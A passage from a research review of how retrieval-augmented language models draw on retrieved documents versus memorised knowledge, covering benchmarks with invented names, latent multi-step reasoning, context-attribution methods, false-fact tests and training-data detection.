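The 2WikiMultihopQA scores also suggest that GPT-4.1-mini may have known many of the facts missing from its documents in Mo and colleagues' experiment, since GPT-4.1 can answer 72.4% of such questions with no documents. On that benchmark the classifier flagged 54.1% of steps, yet the system answered 78.8% of questions correctly, and further searching made no difference. Mo and colleagues conclude instead that most of these flags were false, but they had retrained the classifier for this benchmark, and it agreed with the judge on 97.4% of test steps.

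### Comparing real facts with invented ones

Gu and colleagues isolated the effect of memory by creating two versions of the same collection of documents, one with the real names of people and places and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The invented version also shifts every date by 39 years. A language model tried to identify the real subject of each renamed page, and the researchers removed the pages where it succeeded.

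Both versions have more than 6,000 documents and the same 1,200 multi-step questions, apart from the names and dates. The questions need the same reasoning, but remembered facts are useful only in the real version. The difference in score is therefore a measure of what memory adds:

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

Here $P_R$ is the score on the real version, $P_S$ is the score on the synthetic (invented) version, and $KA$ stands for "knowledge advantage". The scores below are F1 scores for GPT-5-mini, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

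| What the model receives | Real | Invented | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Results of searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the needed documents, with some irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The advantage from memory was larger after a single search than with no documents, and three other models showed the same pattern. One explanation is that the model can combine a partial set of documents with what it remembers. With all the needed documents, the advantage disappeared, and all four models scored 2 to 10 points higher on the invented version. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory can then distract a model from the text.

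Some of the advantage comes from better retrieval, since the retriever relied on a language model. A single search found 56.1% of the needed documents in the real version and 45.0% in the invented one. Bridging probably explains part of the rest. When Gemini 2.0 Flash searched between reasoning steps, retrieval was only about 3 percentage points better in the real version, but the model's F1 score was 8.5 points higher.

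A second task shows models using remembered facts more directly. Gu and colleagues asked models to get from one page to another by following links, and checked how often their written reasoning mentioned things that had not appeared on any page they had visited. In one example, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one such thing in 48% of its steps when it saw only the links, and in 35% when it could also read the pages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share fell from 60% to 15%.

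### Tests that combine trained and retrieved facts

Researchers can also control which facts a model has memorized by training it on them. In *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected web pages about mobile phones. They trained two small open models on the older pages and supplied newer ones as context. Nearly half of the 300 test questions required one fact from the training pages and one from the context.

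The training was only partly successful, raising accuracy on the older facts from 13.3% to 38.3% for one model and from 15.0% to 43.3% for the other. A model cannot fill a gap with a fact it has not retained, so poor recall may explain many failures that look like poor reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that strengthening memory helped the models combine the two sources. However, the models, which were weak by current standards, still had trouble retrieving what they had learned and recognising what they did not know.

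A third approach is to use facts too recent for the model to have learned. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, generated questions from recent scientific papers. Their hybrid benchmark supplies both the text of the papers and a knowledge graph, a network of facts extracted from them. Without either source, four models still answered 23–44% of the questions correctly.

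The type of question explains much of this. Counterfactual questions ask what would happen if some detail were different, and a model can often answer them by reasoning from general knowledge of the field. Without documents, the open model Qwen 2.5 72B, writing out its reasoning, correctly answered 83–92% of the counterfactual questions but only 18–26% of the ordinary multi-step ones. With retrieved text, its accuracy rose to 35–42% on the multi-step questions but fell to 23–49% on the counterfactual ones. Recent sources therefore control for memory less effectively than invented names, which reduced GPT-5-mini's score without documents almost to zero.

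### Joining a recalled fact to one in the documents

How a model answers a multi-step question depends largely on whether it writes out its steps. If it writes "Stanton works at the University of Southampton", the university's name is now in the text, and only a single-step question remains. If it has to give the year immediately, it must identify the university (the "bridge entity") and use it within its internal computation, which researchers call latent reasoning.

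Models are much worse at combining facts without writing out the steps (latent reasoning) than at recalling single facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the compositionality gap, in which a model fails a two-step question although it can answer each step separately. Earlier studies that it reviews found that a model often identifies the answer to the first step (the bridge entity) internally, but its later layers do not use it.

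*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with facts that no model could have seen before. The researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

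Llama 3 8B did better when it had learned one of the facts in its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about the language's creator or release year without naming it. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out steps. It gave only about 65% of the real facts correctly when asked directly, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. It also had some success when both invented facts were in the prompt.

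None of these conditions exactly matches RAG with a missing document, where one fact is in the prompt and the other is in the model's weights. The Scala experiment comes closest, but its new fact was also in the weights. A fact in the prompt is probably easier to use, because the model can read it instead of recalling it.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the internal form a model uses to produce a name may be unsuitable for looking up the next fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as ordinary text. This remains a hypothesis, and training the model to represent the bridge entity (here, Hay) internally did not help.

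Newer models are considerably better at latent reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

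Greenblatt chose questions for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time and for which shortcuts were unlikely. The Gemini result is a little uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. In a further test, Claude Opus 4.5 received tables of all the facts it needed, and it answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly if the prompt repeated the question and the tables. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in recalling the facts rather than combining them.

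Results from less carefully chosen questions overstate how well models reason, because models get some of the answers right through shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance fell almost threefold when researchers removed questions that models could answer by direct association. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also finds signs of shortcut-like memorisation across modern models.

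Shortcuts are a particular problem for RAG because they bypass the documents. If Stanton moved to another university and the move appeared in a retrieved page, a model that followed the steps would look for that university's founding year, but one that had stored a direct link between Stanton and 1862 could still answer 1862.

### When the bridge is wrong

An error in an early step can spread to later steps. Suppose the search misses the page about Stanton and the model wrongly recalls that he works at some other university. If the system searches again before each step, it will look up that university and report its founding year accurately. A reader who checks only the final document will see that it supports the year and will not notice that it describes the wrong university.

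The recalled fact may also be out of date. Lin and colleagues asked three models about Denis Villeneuve's latest film. Two trained in 2023 named *Dune*, from 2021, while one trained in 2024 correctly named *Dune: Part Two*. If a user asked for the running time of the latest film and the documents covered both films, the older models could give the correct running time for the wrong film.

Li and colleagues argue that systems which alternate between reasoning and searching often commit to a path too early, and that after following an irrelevant passage they base later searches on the mistake. Their system searches for several parts of the question before it starts to reason. On MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1, it answered 61.5% of questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for a standard method that alternates from the start. It also found more of the needed documents, so the improvement does not show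 how much harm the early mistakes caused.

Mo and colleagues also found that, on three-step questions, running an extra search at every step lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while running one only at the flagged steps raised it by the same amount. They think the unnecessary passages misled the model at later steps.

A model can get an intermediate fact wrong and still answer the question correctly. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* includes a question about whether the directors of the films *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* come from the same country. One director is Spanish and the other is British. If the documents left out the Spanish director's nationality and the model supplied "French", it would still correctly answer no.

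## Can tests on the output show which source an answer came from?

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the founding year of the University of Southampton. The search finds a page that gives 1862, and the assistant answers 1862. The model may have read the year on the page, recalled it from memory, or done both. A tester who cannot look inside the model can still change the input and see whether the answer changes. The table lists four ways to do this.

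| Test | What the tester does | Informative result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book comparison | Asks again with no documents | The model still answers 1862, so memory was enough | Whether it used memory when it had the page |
| New facts | Asks about events after training ended | A right answer probably came from the documents | How the model treats facts it already knows |
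| Passage removal | Deletes the page and asks again | The answer changes, so it depended on the page | Why an answer stays the same |
| False fact | Changes 1862 to 1871 on the page | 1871 points to the page, 1862 to memory | What the model does when the page is right |

None of these tests requires access to the model's weights or internal activity, but some versions need the probability the model assigns to each word, which not every commercial service provides.

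### Asking again without the documents

The simplest test is a closed-book comparison, in which the tester asks every question once without documents and treats those the model answers correctly as known. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) did this with questions about news events. On events from January 2020 to April 2024, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions correctly (78%), and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly (41%). So for most of these questions, a correct answer from GPT-5.1 when given the right document could have come from either the document or the model's memory.

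A wrong closed-book answer is more informative than a correct one. If the model fails without the documents and succeeds with them, the documents made a difference, though perhaps only by helping the model recall the answer. A single closed-book attempt can also miss knowledge that a second attempt would reveal, which Lai and Huang list as a limitation of their method.

A wrong answer does not show that the model remembers something different from what the document states. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) sorted questions by closed-book accuracy and counted every failure as a conflict between memory and context. But if a model never learned a fact, it has no memory of that fact that could conflict with the document.

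In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about it. When the statement named the wrong author of a book, small models such as GPT-2 almost never gave the right one. These models seemed to be following the context, but they couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement either.

Testers can also compare accuracy with and without documents over a whole set of questions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often various AI agents succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, using information about the other agents. To check whether the models had memorized the published results, the researchers removed that information. The average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, so recall alone can't explain the models' accuracy.

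### Using facts newer than the training data

A model's memory cannot contain an event that happened after its training ended. A correct answer about such an event must have come from the documents, an inference or a guess.

*Scalable Delphi* used this test as a second check, keeping only the agents whose results came out after each model's training. The error rose slightly, to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1. Both increases were within the margin of error, though only 11 agents remained for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus 4.1.

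Asking about recent events does not guarantee that the answers are new to the model. Lai and Huang also tested six models on 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models still answered 1.3–10.0% of them correctly without documents. This may be partly because a question about a recent event can ask for an older fact. The closed-book comparison is therefore worth running on these questions too, unless the test uses invented names and dates, the stricter control described in the previous section.

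Results from new facts may also not apply to old ones, because models treat documents differently when they have no memory to compare them with. Lai and Huang gave models passages containing a false answer and told them to give whichever answer they believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of the older events and 92.0% of the newer ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 33.9% and 80.5%. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that a test using only new facts would greatly overstate how much a model relies on documents for familiar facts.

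Lai and Huang suggest reusing the same questions and passages with later models, whose training will include these events. Researchers could then compare those models with ones trained without information about the events.

### Removing the supporting passage

A tester can check whether an answer depends on a passage by deleting the passage and asking again. If the model no longer gives the same answer, the passage made a difference. If it does, the model may have recalled the answer from memory, another passage may contain it, or the model may have ignored the deleted passage the first time too.

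A more sensitive version scores the passage by how much it raises the probability of the answer. Suppose the model gives "1862" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.93 without it. The passage scores only 0.02, although it states the answer. For a small college missing from the model's training data, the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.02 without the passage, which would then score 0.93.

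The low score has two possible explanations. The model may have recalled 1862 both times, or it may have read the year from the page the first time and recalled it only after the page was deleted. Deleting the page therefore shows whether the model needed it to answer, but not whether the model used it when it was available.

### How ContextCite assigns scores

Deleting one passage at a time also fails when two passages state the same fact, because the model can still get the fact from the remaining passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by taking an answer the model has already given and deleting many parts of the context at once, at random.

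1. Split the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences.
2. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with even odds. Record the choices as a mask $v$, a list in which $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Show the model the remaining sentences and compute $f(v)$, the probability that it would write the original answer. The model does not write a new one.
4. Repeat with other random masks, and fit a linear model to the results:

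$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

5. Take each weight $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

The left-hand side is the logit, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, where a linear model fits better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. LASSO suits this task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of masks required. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Even so, scoring an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it.

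If only one sentence matters, its weight is roughly the difference between the two logits. The table applies this to the example above.

| | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| The model does not know it | 0.95 | 0.02 | 6.84 |

(LASSO would shrink both weights a little, and might reduce the first to zero.)

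Suppose the fact is not in the model's memory but two sentences state it. The answer might have a probability of 0.95 with both sentences, 0.94 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Deleting one sentence at a time would give each a score of 0.01. Random masks delete both sentences in about a quarter of the trials, and a linear fit without the LASSO penalty would give each a weight of about 2.6. That is a clear signal, although the fit is poor because the two effects are not additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the fit on a few extra masks.

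Memory acts like another copy of the sentence, one that masking can't delete. Measuring the page's full contribution would require a trial with neither the page nor the memory, which deleting text can't provide. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may support an answer and still receive a low score because the fact is already in the model's memory. Their method works much better on material that memory can't supply. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

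The method can also miss indirect support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first. When the method scores the second sentence, the first is already part of the answer, so deleting the birth year from the context has little effect on the probability of "34".

Multi-step answers have the same problem. Suppose a model writes that Neville Stanton works at the University of Southampton and then gives the year the university was founded. If a test deletes the page about Stanton, the university's name is still in the answer, so the page would get little credit for the year, even though it led the model to the right university.

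*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also scores sources with a simple model that predicts the effect of removing them. An accurate prediction would still be close to zero if the language model had memorized the fact.

### Testing attribution on knowledge added by training

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested whether such scores can distinguish between text a model has learned and text that is new to it. They fine-tuned (trained further) three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. This raised closed-book accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the models had learned much of the material.

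Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with a context made from six relevant segments, three from the documents used in fine-tuning and three from a collection kept out of it. GPT-4o rewrote the shuffled segments as one continuous text without adding or dropping facts.

Four attribution methods were tested. ContextCite masks random parts of the context, AttriBoT estimates the effect of deleting each segment in turn, and TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most influential parts. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context, so it is not strictly a test on the output.

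None of the four methods labels a segment as known or new, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule that labels a relevant segment as known, meaning already in the weights, if it has little effect on the answer. They measured the share of segments that this rule labelled correctly, where random labels would score 0.5. They included only questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards without documents.

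The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama, and every other combination was also close to 0.5. Changing the threshold for a "low" score did not help.

Fine-tuning also changed which segments the methods ranked as most important. Agreement between the rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores from the three methods that delete text mostly fell, as expected from the arithmetic above. Fine-tuning alters a model in other ways too, so the new knowledge may not explain all of the reordering.

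The near-chance result partly follows from the choice of questions. The model could answer all of them without any documents, so deleting a new segment would have had as little effect as deleting a familiar one. Also, nobody observed which source produced each answer, and the labels record only where each segment came from. The experiment does show that a low score is no evidence that the model learned that text in training. In a real system, the page that supports the answer might score near zero, and a user might discard it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a page that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library.

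### Replacing the fact with a false one

The false-fact test is useful because the retrieved passage and the model's memory give different answers. The reply therefore usually shows which one the model used, as long as no other passage gives the true year.

In the experiment described earlier, Longpre and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and each false answer was of the same type as the true one. Their memorization ratio compares how often the model gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$):

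$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio leaves out the third group, which was often large. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers and found that the model had made up nearly half. One edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The correct translation is "the crazy chicken", but the model answered "the oiled bird".

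Editing a passage can change a model's answer even when the fact stays the same. In a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced names with equivalents, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". The models still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) changed the answer in all the retrieved passages instead of just one. Systems that read many passages together rarely gave the memorized answer if their search usually found the right material. These experiments used older models trained specifically to answer questions from passages.

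Current general-purpose models nearly always follow a false statement in the prompt when nothing else there gives them reason to doubt it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false statement before each of 450 questions, many about films and books. In a second version, the model answered the question from memory before seeing the false statement. A third version, using 100 of the questions, included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

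| Model | Statement alone | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the high figures. In another version, the prompt restated GPT-5.5's closed-book answer before the false statement. The model adopted the false answer about as often when its own answer had been right (98.2%) as when it had been wrong (98.3%).

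The wording of a false claim also affects how often a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims such as "grass is purple". The model followed the claims 90% of the time when the prompt presented them as definite, and 14% when the prompt called them unverified rumours.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of the question could shift the share of answers a model gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. They also found that inserting a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, but lowered it in several newer models.

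Even an instruction to be careful can greatly change how often a model adopts false answers from a passage. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to base their answers mainly on it. On the older events, o4-mini then adopted 87.0% of the false answers, up from 33.9%. In one case, it had correctly named Joe Biden's nominee for health secretary both without a passage and with a false one. Under the new instruction, it gave the false name from the passage.

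*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between memory and context do little harm when a task requires little knowledge, but considerable harm when it requires a lot. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into text. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true data. With a different AI judge, the gap was three to four times as large. *Task Matters* suggests that such judges' own memory may bias them.

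A figure from a false-fact test therefore measures how a model behaves with a particular prompt, task and judge, not a fixed tendency to trust documents or memory.

### Why conflict may not reveal what happens when sources agree

The false-fact test also changes the situation it is meant to explain. In ordinary use, the page usually gives the right year, so there is no conflict between the page and the model's memory. A false year may make the model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't.

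Suppose two models have both memorized the true year. Model A recalls an answer first and changes it only if the page gives a different one. Model B reads the page first and uses its memory only if the page looks wrong.

| | Answer when the page says 1871 | What the test suggests | Real source when the page says 1862 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1871 | It relies on documents | Memory |
| Model B | 1862 | It relies on memory | The page |

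The test correctly identifies the source of each answer when the page is false, but it gives the wrong impression of what both models do when the page is right. Nobody has shown that real models work in exactly these ways. The example shows only that when the two sources agree, the test results are compatible with either one.

Lai and Huang found that a model can treat true and false passages very differently. With the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly whether the passage was true or false. When told to check the passage, it adopted the false answer on 186 of those questions if the passage was false, and declined to answer the same questions if the passage was true. The same happened with o4-mini on 195 of 877 questions.

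One of these questions asked which caucus the politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in 2021. Given a passage with the invented name "Freedom First Caucus", o4-mini repeated it. Given a passage with the true name, "America First Caucus", it abstained. A tester who had tried only the false passage would have concluded that the model takes its answers from documents. (An AI model wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check, so some of these cases may be errors.)

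Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that when memory and context would produce the same text, the output cannot show which one the model used. They tried to detect whether nine open models had seen a given passage in training by comparing what each model did with and without the passage. Their detector combined the generated text, the probabilities of the next words and the model's internal activity. Its average accuracy was 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the text and the probabilities changed the score by less than 0.01 on average, so almost all of the useful information came from the internal activity. A model that saw a passage in training may not have recalled it for a particular answer, so even this detector does not identify the answer's source.

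## Can a model's internal activity show which source it used?

When a retrieved document and the model's memory give the same answer, the output can't show which one the model used. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the source inside open models, whose internal activity anyone can record. They have found signals that distinguish reading from recall when only one of the two is possible. These signals are much harder to check when both are possible, because nobody knows which source the model used.

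### Probing answers with one possible source

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a hidden state $h$ and outputs a probability $p$, such as the probability that the model is answering from memory:

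$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from $w$, then adds the products and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers set $w$ and $b$ by training the probe on examples with known labels. If the probe then predicts the labels of new examples well, the hidden states contain the relevant information, but the model may not use it.

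The hard part is obtaining the labels. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which each answer is meant to have only one possible source. They prepared it separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose up to three names from it.
2. Test whether the model can produce each name without reading it. One prompt is a question, one is a short dialogue, and one is the passage itself, cut off just before the name. If any of them elicits the name, count it as known.
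3. If the name is known, delete every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
4. If the name is unknown, leave it in the passage and delete a different name, so that the model has to copy it.
5. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name and let the model complete it. Save the hidden states at the first token the model writes and at the last token of the name.

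For example, a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265 mentions King Henry III. If a model has memorized who was king, it is given the passage with his name removed and must supply it from memory.

This gave 24,000–27,000 examples per model. Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the two classes and reaches 1 when every prediction is right. A linear probe on the final layer scored about 0.84 at the first token. A probe that learned a weighted average of all the layers scored 0.91–0.92 at the first token and 0.94–0.96 at the last token of the name. At the first token, the most useful layers were layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 19 of 32 in Mistral and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the score by only about 0.01.

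### What the probe may be detecting

In AttriWiki, the names that come from memory are also well known and missing from the passage. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how familiar a name is, or whether the model is repeating a word from its prompt. The wording of the passages also differs slightly between the two classes, and classifiers given only the text scored 0.65–0.68.

Brink and colleagues tested these explanations on two question sets that the probe had not been trained on: SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing each answer, and WebQuestions, which supplies no passage. The table shows how often the weighted-average probe, using the first token, gave each verdict.

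| Is the fact in memory? | What the passage contains | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No, by a closed-book test | The answer (SQuAD) | Context, 92–99.6% |
| Presumably | No passage (WebQuestions) | Memory, 96–99.6% |
| Yes | Unrelated text | Memory, 92% |
| Yes | Unrelated text that includes the answer's wording | Memory, 72% |
| Yes | The answer | Context, 87% |

A probe that only detects whether the prompt contains a passage could produce the first two results. The third result rules this out, because the prompt contained a passage and the verdict was still usually "memory". In the fourth test, on Llama, the correct name appeared in text unrelated to the question, and the share of "memory" verdicts fell to 72%, so the probe responds partly to repeated words. The neural network version responded to them much more, and its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance.

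The last row is the ordinary RAG case, in which the document states something the model already knows. The result shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether a fact is in memory. But it doesn't show that 87% of those answers came from the passage, because there were no labels to check the probe's outputs against. Models may well take a fact from the passage even when they know it, but a probe that reacts to repeated words would also tend to return "context" when the model had recalled the name.

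The probe transferred less well to questions where a false statement contradicted the model's memory. It scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for a 2024 probe by Tighidet and colleagues trained on such conflicts. Performance also varied by subject. For Mistral, the score was 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on questions about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

Brink and colleagues then examined cases where the probe's prediction didn't match the source the model needed. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe predicted "context" rather than "memory". When the model didn't know the fact and the passage contained it, the error rate was about 30% higher if the probe predicted "memory" rather than "context". These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to 34% and 26%,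 respectively. Many answers were wrong even when the prediction matched the needed source, since a model can misread a passage or recall a fact incorrectly.

A system could use such mismatches as a warning to search again or check an answer. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. But each model needs its own probe, and an update to the model may require a new one. The method also works best for short factual answers, which have a clear name to examine.

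### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

Yu and colleagues start from the case that AttriWiki avoids, in which the document repeats text the model may have seen in training. For the detector described earlier, they ask a model to continue a passage, once with the full passage in the prompt and once without it. At each layer $\ell$, they take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from both runs and compute

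$$LTS_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

$LTS$, short for "latent trajectory shift", measures how far the document moves the hidden state along a fixed direction $v_\ell$. The hidden state is $h_\ell^c$ with the document (the context) and $h_\ell^0$ without it. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if the difference between the two states were (3, 4) and $v_\ell$ were (0.6, 0.8), $LTS$ would be 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

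To choose $v_\ell$, Yu and colleagues computed the differences for 100 passages and took the direction in which those differences varied most (the first principal component). This step needs no labels. A classifier then used the scores from 10–23 layers and a few measures of the output to predict whether each of 250 passages was in the model's training data.

The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data. Across nine models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Likelihood baselines, which use only the probability the model assigns to the passage's words, reached 0.55–0.60.

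Those baselines had less information, since they did not use the two runs or the hidden states. In a closer comparison, a classifier that used only the final hidden state of the passage, without any continuation task, had an average AUC of 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method. It did better than the full method on both Llama models. Much of the signal therefore seems to be available from the passage alone, before the model generates an answer to attribute.

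Yu and colleagues also tried using the labels to choose the direction, which raised the AUC to 0.97–0.98 in three models. But the test included the 100 labelled passages they used to find the direction, so these figures may be too high.

As they stress, detecting that a document was probably in the training data does not show which source produced a particular answer. If a web page about the University of Southampton was in the training data, the detector should flag it whether the model recalled the date 1862 or took it from the page. If a new page repeats a fact that the model learned elsewhere, the model could recall that fact even though the detector doesn't flag the page.

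### Could the detector be recognising dates?

The method may not even detect training data. Its main benchmark, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 count as training data, and pages from 2023 onwards count as unseen. The two groups therefore also differ in age, which is often obvious from the text. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) lists examples from the unseen group, including one that opens by dating the 95th Academy Awards to March 12, 2023.

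Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the groups are easy to separate without a language model. A classifier that only counted words recognised 94.7% of the older passages while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones as older. The best published method that examined a model recognised 43.2% at the same error rate. Hidden states contain information about the words in a passage, so a classifier trained on them could learn to tell old events from new ones.

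Yu and colleagues ran three checks, none of which held the date constant. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06, rewording the prompts made little difference, and shuffling the labels reduced the AUC to chance. Shuffling would also reduce the AUC of a date detector to chance, because it breaks the link between the labels and the dates too.

The results on other benchmarks fit the same explanation.

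| Benchmark | Counted as training data | Counted as unseen | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | 0.71–0.95 |
| BookMIA | Books from a known training collection | Books first published in 2023 or later | 0.84–0.97 |
| MIMIR | Wikipedia text from the Pile's training set | Wikipedia text from the Pile's test set | 0.49–0.55 |

BookMIA also has a date gap, and Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 on it by counting words. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built MIMIR, which has no such gap, from the Pile, a public collection of training text whose makers had set part aside for testing. The detector did no better than chance on MIMIR.

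Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to the two groups coming from different collections of text. But Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same source, as Yu and colleagues themselves write in another appendix. Groups from different collections would also normally be easier to tell apart.

Duan and colleagues had already found that a date gap can make a test appear to work. For a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, the best of five simpler tests had an AUC of 0.58 on Wikipedia text with no gap. When they replaced the unseen passages with articles from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.80.

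The MIMIR result doesn't prove that the detector recognises dates, because the benchmark's labels may be wrong for these models. The labels are accurate for models trained on the Pile, but Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were trained on other collections, which probably include Wikipedia articles from both groups. If so, even a perfect detector would have failed, because there was no difference between the groups for it to find.

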